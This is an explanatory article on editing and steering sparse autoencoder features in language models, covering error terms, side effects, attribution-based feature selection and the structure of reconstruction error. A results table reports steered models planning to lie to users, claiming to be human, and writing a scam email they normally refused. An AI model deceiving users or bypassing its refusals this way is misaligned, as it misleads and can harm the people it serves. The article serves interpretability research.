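When a model runs on a reconstruction, its predictions change even if nobody has edited a feature. This makes it hard to find out what a feature does, because the effect of an edit gets mixed up with the effect of everything the reconstruction missed. Researchers usually avoid the problem by adding back the error term:

$$\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$$

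The second equation is true by definition for any activation and any autoencoder. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) write activations in this form and treat the error as part of the model's computation, alongside the features.

### Editing a feature

Templeton and colleagues describe the standard way to edit a feature in an appendix, and Jørgensen and Hansen use the same procedure:

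1. Encode the activation $x$ to get the feature activations $f$, and decode them to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Subtract the reconstruction from the activation to get the error $\varepsilon$.
3. Change the activation of one feature, which gives a new list $f'$, and decode again.
4. Add the error from step 2 to the new reconstruction, and run the later layers on the sum.

The result is simpler than the procedure suggests. The edited activation is

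$$x' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f'_i\, d_i + \varepsilon,$$

and the error is $\varepsilon = x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_i f_i\, d_i$. Substituting the second into the first gives

$$x' = x + \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\, d_i.$$

The decoder bias and every unchanged feature cancel. If no feature changes, $x'$ equals $x$ and the model behaves as before, apart from rounding.

So the edit doesn't require computing the reconstruction. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of a vision model, keeps the original activation and adds only the change along the feature's decoder direction, because decoding the edited features could introduce errors in every dimension. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) likewise switches a feature off by subtracting the feature's activation times its decoder direction from the residual stream.

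We must compute the error before changing the feature. Otherwise, the error would include the change, and adding it back would undo the edit.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, also write interventions as vectors added to the activation, with the error kept. The common edits look like this:

| Edit to feature $i$ | Vector added to the activation | Needs the encoder? | Effect on a token where the feature is inactive |
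|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed amount $\alpha$ | $\alpha\, d_i$ | No | Adds $\alpha\, d_i$ |
| Clamp to a value $c$ | $(c - f_i)\, d_i$ | Yes | Adds $c\, d_i$ |
| Multiply by $\gamma$ | $(\gamma - 1) f_i\, d_i$ | Yes | None |
| Set to zero | $-f_i\, d_i$ | Yes | None |
| Set to its average $\bar{f}_i$ | $(\bar{f}_i - f_i)\, d_i$ | Yes | Adds $\bar{f}_i\, d_i$ |

Adding a fixed amount of a feature requires only its decoder direction, not the encoder or the rest of the dictionary. The other edits depend on the feature's current value, so any error in the encoder's estimate carries over to the edit. If the encoder reads 1.0 when the true strength is 1.25, setting the feature to zero leaves 0.25 of it in place.

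A clamp value can also be negative. Templeton and colleagues note that this simply adds a negative multiple of the decoder direction.

### The worked example, edited

In the earlier example, the activation was $x = (2, 1)$, the feature activations were $f = (1.5, 0, 1.0)$ and the error was $(-0.1, 0.2)$. The table shows the effect of clamping feature 3, whose decoder direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, to different values. The last column gives the feature activations we get by encoding the edited activation again.

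| Feature 3 | Without the error | With the error | Features after encoding again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (1.0) | (2.1, 0.8) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0, 1.0) |
| 0 | (1.5, 0) | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (3.3, 2.4) | (3.2, 2.6) | (2.7, 1.4, 3.0) |
| −1 | (0.9, −0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

With the error term added back, setting feature 3 to zero changes the activation by $(-0.6, -0.8)$, which is exactly the negative of the feature's decoder direction. Without the error term, the activation changes by $(-0.5, -1.0)$, which combines the edit with the reconstruction error.

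Although we edited only feature 3, feature 1 falls from 1.5 to 0.9. Its encoder direction, $(1, 0)$, has a dot product of 0.6 with feature 3's decoder direction, so removing 1.0 of feature 3 lowers feature 1 by 0.6. For the same reason, clamping feature 3 to 3 raises feature 1 to 2.7 and switches on feature 2, which was inactive before. In general, changing feature $i$ by an amount $\Delta$ changes the encoder's output for feature $j$, before the activation function, by

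$$\Delta\,(w_j \cdot d_i),$$

where $w_j$ is the encoder direction of feature $j$.

These side effects depend on the encoder. If it used the tilted direction $(1, -0.75)$ from the earlier section for feature 1, feature 1 would not change, because that direction is perpendicular to feature 3. But the language model's later layers also use dot products to read the stream, and any layer that reads along $(1, 0)$ will get a result 0.6 lower, whatever the encoder does. Changing one number in the feature list can therefore change several of the values that the model reads from the stream.

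Feature 3 comes back at exactly 3.0 in the third row only because its encoder and decoder directions have a dot product of 1. Training doesn't enforce this, so a feature in a real autoencoder may not return the value we set.

### Choices that affect the result

The formula for $x'$ applies to one activation at one layer. An experiment on a whole text involves further choices, which its write-up should state.

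**Recomputed or stored errors.** Templeton and colleagues calculate the error from the activation that reaches the layer during the edited run. We could instead run the unedited model first, store its errors, and add them as constants during the edited run. If the text is fixed and we edit only one layer, both methods give the same result, because nothing before that layer has changed. They differ if we also edit an earlier layer, or once the edited model writes different text, for which we have no stored errors.

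Suppose an edit at an earlier layer changes the activation from $(2, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$. The encoder now gives $(2.5, 0, 1.6)$, and the reconstruction is $(3.46, 1.28)$. Adding a recomputed error returns $(3, 1)$, which preserves the earlier edit. Adding the stored error $(-0.1, 0.2)$ gives $(3.36, 1.48)$, so the change from the original activation becomes $(1.36, 0.48)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

With stored errors, the effect of an earlier edit can reach later layers only through the features. Stored errors are therefore useful for testing whether the features correctly describe how the model responds to changes. To change the behaviour of the real model, it is better to recompute the errors.

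In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLPs with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. For a given prompt, they add the stored errors and hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values, so the result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. When they perturbed both models, however, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it further away.

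Researchers differ in which tokens they edit. Templeton and colleagues edit every token of every input, and Jørgensen and Hansen include the marker at the start of the text. Guo and colleagues add a fixed amount only at the final token, but they set features to zero at every token except the first. If we remove a feature only from the final token, attention heads in later layers can still get it from earlier tokens. The first token needs particular care because its activation vector is often extremely long (see the previous section).

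Editing every image patch can also change unrelated parts of the image. *From Activation to Intervention* reduces this by restricting each edit to the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches.

The residual stream carries an edit forward, so adding the same vector at layers 10 and 11 gives about twice the intended change from layer 11 onwards. Clamping reduces this problem if the second autoencoder has a matching feature, because its encoder detects the first edit and the clamp adds only what is still needed to reach the target value.

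Ameisen and colleagues face the same problem because each of their features contributes to several layers. They calculate the edited MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed. This prevents double counting but also blocks knock-on effects within the range. Recomputing the features layer by layer would include those effects, but errors could build up with each round of encoding and decoding.

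Autoencoders at later layers also receive activations that earlier interventions have altered, which may be unlike their training data. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, studied this by splicing reconstructions into four layers of Pythia-1.4B without the error terms. With standard autoencoders, loss rose far less than the sum of the rises from splicing each layer separately, especially when few features were active. We therefore can't predict the effect of intervening at several layers by adding up the effects of each intervention alone.

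With 80 or more active features per token, Poduval and colleagues got closer to a simple sum by training each later autoencoder only on what a linear map from the earlier layer couldn't predict. Adding a recomputed error at every layer would remove the damage from splicing, but the later encoders would still receive edited activations.

**Units.** Many autoencoders work on rescaled activations, so we have to convert the edit back to the model's own scale. If the autoencoder divides activations by $s$, the vector to add is

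$$s\,(f'_i - f_i)\, d_i.$$

With $s = 50$ and a decoder direction of length 1, raising a feature by 2 should move the activation by 100. Without multiplying by $s$, the edit would move it by only 2, and the feature might seem to have no effect. If the autoencoder rescales each activation to length 1, as Gao and colleagues' design does, $s$ varies between tokens, so the same change in a feature produces a larger edit on a longer activation.

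Clamp values also need units, because papers report them on different scales. Templeton and colleagues give them as multiples of the feature's maximum activation over the training data, usually between −10 and 10. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features in Gemma 2 9B to raw activation values between 100 and 575.

Software can also change the activations. According to the *Usage Guide* for SAELens, a library for using sparse autoencoders, one common way of loading a language model processes its activations by default, which may break an autoencoder trained on raw activations.

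### What an exact match leaves open

Adding the error back guarantees that any difference between the edited and unedited runs comes from the vector we added in the edit. It doesn't guarantee that the features explain the model, that the edit removed the whole concept, or that the model ever produces activations like the edited one.

Adding the error back would reproduce the model exactly even with a useless autoencoder. If the reconstruction were always zero, the error would be the whole activation. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest set of transcoders for an 18-layer model on prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Without the stored errors, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. Adding the stored errors makes the match exact on every prompt, but it doesn't explain the cases that didn't match without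 them.

The error can also contain part of a concept that we meant to remove. Suppose the model built $(2, 1)$ from 1.25 of $d_1$ and 1.25 of $d_3$. The encoder read these as 1.5 and 1.0, so the error contains the difference:

$$\varepsilon = -0.25\, d_1 + 0.25\, d_3 = (-0.1, 0.2)$$

Setting feature 3 to zero removes 1.0 of $d_3$ and leaves 0.25, a fifth of the original amount. If we encode the result again, feature 3 is zero because the remaining amount is below its threshold. The model could still use that remainder, so the zero doesn't show that the concept is gone.

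This may be one reason why setting features to zero often has little effect. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output meaningfully. They suspect this is because their edits capture only part of the model's mechanisms, even when the features play the expected roles.

An edit can also create an activation that the model would never produce. Clamping feature 3 to −1 gives $(0.8, -0.6)$. If real activations are non-negative combinations of the three decoder directions, neither coordinate can be negative, so the model could not produce this one. Large positive clamps carry a similar risk, and Templeton and colleagues typically had to go beyond a feature's observed range to get interesting results. The model does respond to such an activation, but we may learn little from that response about what the feature does in ordinary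 text.

Guo and colleagues give a more general version of this problem. If all the activations from a set of prompts lie on a horizontal line, two models could give the same outputs everywhere on that line and still respond in opposite ways to a vertical edit. We couldn't tell the models apart using any statistic calculated from those activations and outputs, including the correlations that researchers often use to choose features. We would have to make the edit or calculate the gradient of the output in the vertical direction.

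For the median fixed edit, close to 100% fell outside the space spanned by the differences between observed activations. However, each group had at most eleven prompts, so these differences spanned at most ten dimensions, while the edits could point anywhere in a much larger space. The result means that the effects of the edits couldn't be predicted from the prompts in the study, but the model might still produce such activations on other text.

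### When to leave the error out

To test whether the features alone are enough for the model to do something, we should leave the error term out. Adding it back would let the model succeed even if the features had missed everything important.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer, Mary, to John. To test whether the reconstructions were sufficient, they inserted the reconstructions into the parts of the model responsible for the task and checked how much of this preference remained.

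They also tested whether the reconstructions were necessary, by keeping the error and replacing each reconstruction with its average over the task's prompts:

$$x \;\to\; \mathbb{E}[\hat{x}] + \varepsilon$$

The second test compared the damage from replacing the features while leaving the error intact with the damage from replacing the whole activation with its average. If the features contain everything the task needs, the two replacements should do about equal damage. If the model still does well with only the error intact, the error must contain useful information. An autoencoder could pass the first test and fail the second if the features and the error both contained the answer. Neither test can show whether any particular feature represents the right concept.

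Makelov and colleagues applied their edits to the original activation. To change one name into another, for example, they subtracted features active on the original prompt and added features from a prompt with the new name. These edits left the error term in place.

We can also study an edit without adding the error back, by comparing two spliced runs, one edited and one not. Both runs contain the reconstruction's mistakes, so the difference between them comes from the edit. But the comparison applies to a damaged version of the model, and later layers may respond differently when their input is already wrong. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

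It's easy to leave the error out by accident, since in SAELens, for example, the error term is off by default. One example in its guide sets the ten strongest features on each token to zero and passes the decoder's output straight to the later layers, so the result includes the effects of both the ablation and the reconstruction error. A simple check is to run the same code without the edit. If the code handles the error correctly, the model's predictions should not change.

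## What happens when a feature is turned up, down or off?

A feature's label comes from the texts that activate it, so it is only a guess about how the feature affects the model's output. Researchers can test that guess by changing the feature's activation. In the best-known tests, Templeton and colleagues (2024) clamped one feature at a time in Claude 3 Sonnet, using the procedure from the previous section, and compared the model's answers with its usual ones. The settings below are multiples of the feature's highest activation in the training data.

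| Feature | Clamped to | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Described itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | Mentioned a bridge when giving directions to a nearby shop |
| Code error | 3× | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5× | Ignored a bug and gave the output of the corrected code |
| Addition | 5× | Gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
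| Secrecy | 5× | Planned to lie to the user in its written reasoning |
| Internal conflict | 2× | Admitted that it couldn't forget a word on request |
| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write |
| AI assistant | −2× | Said that it was a person |

The code-error feature had the most thorough tests. It activated on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on other mistakes such as dividing by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. Turning it up made the model report a type error in a function that correctly added two numbers. Turning it down made the model treat a misspelled variable as correct. When the feature was turned down and the prompt ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the mistake, though this depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

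The effects in both directions are good evidence that the label fits. Almost any large disturbance might make a model produce faulty output, but we wouldn't expect an arbitrary one to make it correct a bug. Still, the researchers selected these examples, so we can't infer from them how often a feature's label predicts the effect of editing it.

### How far a feature can go

Most of these settings are far outside the range that occurs in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspected that they needed such extreme settings because they changed only one feature at a time. In a text about the Golden Gate Bridge, related features would normally be active too, so a single feature would have to be much stronger to have the same effect as the whole group. They didn't test this explanation. At about 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model usually produced nonsense, such as the same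 token repeated endlessly.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured how strongly features can be steered before the model's performance drops. It tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in the same model, using steering factors from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, stayed close to normal for all 29 features. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply. If these factors use the same units as the earlier experiments, the Golden Gate Bridge setting of 10 was high enough to make the model less capable.

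Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt object that a feature could pass this accuracy test simply because it has little effect on the model. That is a fair criticism of the accuracy results, but Anthropic also found that the model's answers about bias and politics changed substantially within the same range.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the basic experiments on the open model Llama 3.1 8B with public autoencoders. Steering often worked. For example, the model normally continued "My favorite drink is" by writing about a margarita, but with a coffee feature at a coefficient of 2 it wrote about coffee. Their coefficients use different units from Anthropic's, so we can't compare the numbers directly.

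Other features responded less predictably to changes in strength. At a coefficient of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar was breaking down. A feature labelled as pigeon-related changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10. Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to make the output chaotic in early layers, and had little effect in late ones. These are individual examples with a fixed random seed, so they show that steering can be fragile but not how often it fails.

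### Effects on other topics

Anthropic also tested whether turning each feature up or down changed the model's answers only on the topic in the feature's label. It used BBQ, a bias test that scores how strongly a model's answers rely on stereotypes, and political questions that asked the model to choose between positions on abortion and immigration. Some of the largest effects were on other topics.

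| Feature | What changed | Change as the factor rose from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |

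The anti-abortion feature didn't appear to be active on text about immigration, but it changed answers about immigration much more than the immigration feature did. The "gender bias awareness" feature increased measured bias, which its label might not suggest. Anthropic notes that an automatic label describes the topic of the texts that activate a feature, but not whether the feature makes the model more or less biased.

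Some features had broad effects that researchers might want. Steering a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" at a factor of 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, while accuracy on the bias test stayed about the same. The measurements were noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They also steered the question's tokens, so some of the change may come from how the model processed the question.

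### Detecting a concept without producing it

Anthropic points out that a feature's effect on the output need not match the contexts in which it is active. Labels are usually based only on when the encoder activates a feature, while its effect on the output depends on the decoder direction and how later layers respond to it. For example, a feature for Portuguese might help the model process a Portuguese quotation in an English text without making it write in Portuguese.

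For a small edit, we can calculate the effect from the gradient $g$, which gives the rate at which an output changes as the activation moves along each coordinate. If we raise feature $i$ by $\Delta$ on one token, the output changes by approximately

$$\Delta\,(d_i \cdot g).$$

In the earlier worked example, feature 3 had the decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the output is the log-probability of some token and its gradient is $(0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so a small increase in feature 3 has no effect on that token's probability, even if the feature detects its concept well. Increasing feature 1, which has the direction $(1, 0)$, would raise the log-probability by 0.8 per unit.

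Correlations in ordinary text can hide the difference between predicting a model's output and affecting it. Guo and colleagues give the example of an activation whose two coordinates are always equal, in a model whose output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output.

In 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguished features that respond to the input from features that drive the output. They concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right features. Guo and colleagues cite their work among several studies in which evidence that a feature responds to the input rarely coincided with evidence that it drives the output. The Claude 3 Sonnet experiments had already given a hint of this, because the effect of switching a feature off correlated much better with a gradient-based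 estimate than with how active the feature was, as Ronge and colleagues point out.

Sometimes a feature's label correctly describes neither what activates the feature nor how it affects the output. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to coffee" that was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they turned it down strongly, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Both the feature's activity and its effect were tied to the letters rather than to coffee.

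### Choosing features by their effect

If activity is a poor guide to effect, researchers should measure or estimate a feature's effect before choosing it. Guo and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They selected features using 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755, measuring the log-probability of the correct answer.

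They compared two predictions of an edit's effect. The first came from a linear probe, which regressed the outcome on how strongly each activation pointed along the feature's direction. The second, which they call the feature's attribution, was the gradient calculation above, averaged over prompts. It takes one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation used to find gradients in training.

The probe greatly overestimated the effects. For the median feature, the attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's prediction, depending on the model. The attribution matched the measured effects of small edits almost exactly.

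The attribution also did better than the probe at predicting the effect of setting single features to zero. It correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, against 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below chance partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token, and many of the features were active only on earlier tokens.

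Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed this probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, but the importance test also did poorly in the wider comparison. In 28 tests, the methods were used to pick the feature that would have the largest effect when steered at its highest observed activation. The attribution picked the right feature 16 times, the importance test three times and the probe once.

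The attribution is reliable only for fairly small edits. At a feature's maximum activation, the attribution still nearly always had the right sign, but at five times the maximum it was off by more than half the real effect for most features. The Claude 3 Sonnet experiments mostly used settings between 2 and 10 times the maximum, so a gradient would be useful for shortlisting features for such edits but couldn't replace testing them. A feature with a large effect on an answer's probability also may not produce the concept a researcher wants.

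#### Features that predict wrong answers

A feature can affect a model's behavior and still be useless for correcting its errors. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They tested the 1-billion- and 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models on eight datasets, using the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders.

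Feature activations contained information about errors. Classifiers using activations at the last token of the prompt separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But many of the predictive features also depended on the layout of the prompt, the letter of the correct answer or similar details. Of 81,304 candidate features from the question, the options, the final token and the model's written reasoning, only 2,205 passed screening for these and other problems. After ranking them and checking whether their decoder directions pointed towards particular answers, the researchers kept 55.

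They then edited one feature at a time, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. The main measure was the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer.

| Edits to the question or options | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the margin, ignoring sign | 0.187 | 0.146 |
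| Wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |

The selected features corrected wrong answers at more than three times the rate of the random ones, but almost every wrong answer stayed wrong. In 41,280 edits to the question or options, the selected features corrected 35 answers and made 36 correct ones wrong. The direction of the effect also wasn't stable when the researchers reordered the options or reworded the prompt. At the final token, the selected features moved the margin less than random ones did.

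Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false answers. Its features changed the margin at the final token by an average of 1.76, more than ten times as much as the team's own features did, but 3,650 edits corrected only five answers and made nine correct answers wrong. About 95% of its features failed the screening. These tests changed one feature at a time in small models, so they don't rule out corrections that use several features together. They show that neither predicting errors nor strongly influencing the answer is enough to make a feature useful for fixing errors.

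#### AI agents as feature hunters

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could choose features. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, and had to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test texts and saw which features were active on them. Ten agents attempted 20 tasks, three times each. The researchers compared the agents' choices with features that human experts had selected, many of them through Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features.

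The detection score measured how well a feature separated texts expressing the concept from other texts, including deliberately confusing ones. For the steering score, a language model rated how strongly the output expressed the concept, and the score included only the gain over both the normal output and the output after a random edit of the same size. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Features chosen by | Detection | Steering |
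|---|---|---|
| Experts | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Best agent on each measure | 92.9 | 31.5 |

Kimi K3 had the best detection score and Grok 4.6 had the best steering score. The agents could be good at ruling out misleading features. For example, Claude Opus 5 rejected a candidate feature for "cat" after finding that it was more active on "copycat killer" than on sentences about cats.

The difference in steering is harder to interpret. The agents could measure activations during their search but couldn't test steering, so they had to choose features for steering using evidence about activation. The experts' features included some from public steering presets, which presumably already worked. The result is therefore weaker evidence of the agents' skill than of how poorly activations predict steering. Even the experts' features scored far below perfect on steering.

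The Portuguese task shows that one feature can steer better than another despite being less active on the relevant text. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that was much less active on Portuguese text than the expert's, but scored slightly higher on steering, at 88.8 against 85.0. Steering with this feature made the model introduce itself in Portuguese when asked in English. Four other agents chose features with no steering effect, though at least some of these also detected Portuguese poorly. The one Claude Opus 5 submitted was more active on an English control sentence than on its Portuguese equivalent.

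Steering can also score well while damaging the output. On a task about property listings, Kimi K3 chose a broader feature than some other agents. That feature produced more property-related text, but the share of degenerate outputs rose from 32.5% to 52.5%.

### Side effects of an edit

**Overlapping directions.** As the previous section showed, raising one feature also changes what later layers read along any direction that overlaps with it. This could explain some of the unintended effects Anthropic found. Anthropic itself suggests that they occur because the concepts behind the features are correlated.

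One method tries to account for this overlap in advance. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, published in November, describes a set of texts by how often each feature is active in it. If a feature is active with probability $p$ in one set and $q$ in another, the difference between the sets on that feature is

$$H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

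This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the feature is equally common in both sets, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the feature is always active in one set and never in the other. If the feature is active with probability 0.1 in one set and 0.5 in the other, the divergence is about 0.10.

The method looks for a combination of decoder directions that would make the model's activations more like those on the target texts, with the divergence added up over all features. For a small added vector $v$, it estimates that the probability of feature $j$ being active changes in proportion to

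$$p_j(1-p_j)\,(w_j \cdot v),$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's encoder direction. This includes features that nobody meant to change. The method adds decoder directions one at a time, adjusting the strengths of those already chosen, and rejects any that would take the activations too far from a reference set of texts.

Morise used this to make models ask a certain type of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives, without naming the type in the prompt. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, 80% to 100% of the questions were of the intended type, depending on which of seven types was the target. An existing method based on differences in average activation scored between 59.5% and 99.5%. These figures use the best settings for each type, so they are somewhat optimistic. Results on Llama 3.1 8B varied more, from 44% for questions about causes to 97% for questions about consequences,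 and the existing method did better on one type.

In a separate safety experiment, Morise examined the ten most influential features that a simpler version of the method selected. Four responded to safety-related content or to phrases that accept or refuse a request. The other six responded to conversational phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", so someone searching labels for "safety" would probably have missed those six.

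**Features that normally occur together.** Ronge and colleagues found five features with labels about coffee in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They chose a group of words to suit each label and measured all five features on every group. The features' activity didn't follow the labels, and three of the five were active on every group. Switching off one such feature may therefore leave much of the information about coffee in place. Turning up only one can create a combination of active features that rarely occurs in ordinary text, which may partly explain why extreme settings lead to nonsense.

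Later layers may also restore what an edit removed. Even if we switch off a feature at every token, a later MLP may recompute the same concept from other information in the stream. The output could then stay almost the same even if the model normally uses the feature. A small effect from switching a feature off is therefore weak evidence that the feature is unimportant.

The effect of adding a vector to the residual stream can persist through later layers. Morise added a steering vector to Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16, on a single token, and measured feature activity at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31. At all four layers, the distance from the target texts changed smoothly with the strength of the edit and was smallest at roughly the same strength. But little of the effect seemed to carry over to the next token, so steering a whole answer requires repeating the edit at every token.

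## What does the error contain, and does the model use it?

A wider dictionary leaves a smaller error term, but the gains slow down as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of autoencoders of many sizes trained on GPT-4's activations. For a width of $n$ and $k$ active features per token, the share of variance left unexplained is roughly

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k}\; n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} \;+\; e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}.$$

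The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second doesn't depend on width, so it sets a floor on the error. With 64 active features, the floor is 19%, and the formula gives a total error of 37% for a dictionary of 131,000 features, 31% for a million and 26% for 16 million. Halving the part above the floor takes a dictionary about 37 times as wide. Doubling the number of active features to 128 lowers the floor only to 18%.

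Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor on the reconstruction error. An autoencoder with unlimited features could have a separate direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature. The floor is extrapolated from the widths they tested, but the formula fitted their results much worse without it.

### What could cause a floor

One possible cause of the error is that the dictionary hasn't learned the rarer features. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept depended predictably on how often the concept occurred. Concepts too rare to get a feature stay in the error. This part of the error should keep shrinking as dictionaries grow, so it explains a slow decline in the error better than a permanent floor.

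The activation may also contain something that a few fixed directions can't capture, such as noise or a concept that varies in several dimensions at once. Or the encoder may be too weak to accurately estimate the strengths of features already in the dictionary, and adding more features doesn't correct this.

Gao and colleagues suggest that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones are harder to learn. As an extreme case, they trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions. The error scaled as the width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 Small. Doubling the width therefore removed about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. If real activations contained some noise, the error from that noise would hardly fall over the widths anyone can train, and the curve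 of error against width would appear to level off.

### Predicting the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate these causes by testing how much of the error they could predict from the activation. They ran public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 tokens, then fitted their predictors on 150,000 of them and tested on the rest.

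A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. A linear map from the activation to the whole error vector predicted 15% to 72% of the error, depending on the model, layer and dictionary. The map did worse for wider dictionaries and for those with more active features.

Shrinkage could explain part of this, since the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. But if the map only corrected the length, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, and their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

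Unlearned features would explain why the size of the error is so predictable. Suppose each unlearned feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$, and their directions $y_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to everything else in the activation. The squared length of the error is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features that are present. The dot product of the activation with $\sum_i s_i y_i$ gives the same number, so a linear probe could predict the squared length perfectly. Real features overlap and vary in strength, which would make the prediction less accurate.

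Wider and narrower dictionaries mostly have large errors on the same tokens. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted the squared length of each token's error in a wider dictionary by multiplying its value in a narrower one by a single constant. The predictions got worse as the difference in width grew, but they remained good. Researchers can therefore use a small autoencoder to find the difficult tokens before training a large one.

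### Linear and nonlinear error

The linear map also splits the error into two parts. If $B$ is the best map, the linear error is $Bx$ and the nonlinear error is the remainder, $\varepsilon - Bx$. In a middle layer of each Gemma model, with the number of active features held fixed, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew wider, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. At the other layers tested, the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat, though there were fewer autoencoders to compare.

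To explain this pattern, Engels and colleagues model the activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component $D$, which could be noise or anything else that a few directions can't represent. If $y_i$ is a feature's true direction and $w_i$ its true strength, and the autoencoder has learned only some of the features, the error is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_{i\ \text{not learned}} w_i\, y_i \;+\; D \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{learned}} \big(w_i\, y_i - \hat{w}_i\, \hat{y}_i\big),$$

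where $\hat{w}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the autoencoder's versions. The last sum is the introduced error, which comes from getting learned features wrong. The error in the earlier worked example can be entirely of this kind, because the encoder may only have misjudged the strengths of two features that were already in the dictionary.

A linear map can pick out unlearned features if they lie in directions the learned ones don't use much. It's much worse at predicting introduced error, because the encoder has thresholds. Consider a feature whose true strength is $a$ and whose encoder outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 0.5)$. The error equals $a$ until $a$ reaches 0.5, then stays at 0.5 for larger values, so no multiple of $a$ fits both parts. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linear error is mostly unlearned features and dense structure, and the nonlinear error is mostly introduced by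 the autoencoder. A wider dictionary learns more features but still introduces the same sorts of errors when encoding them, so only the linear part shrinks.

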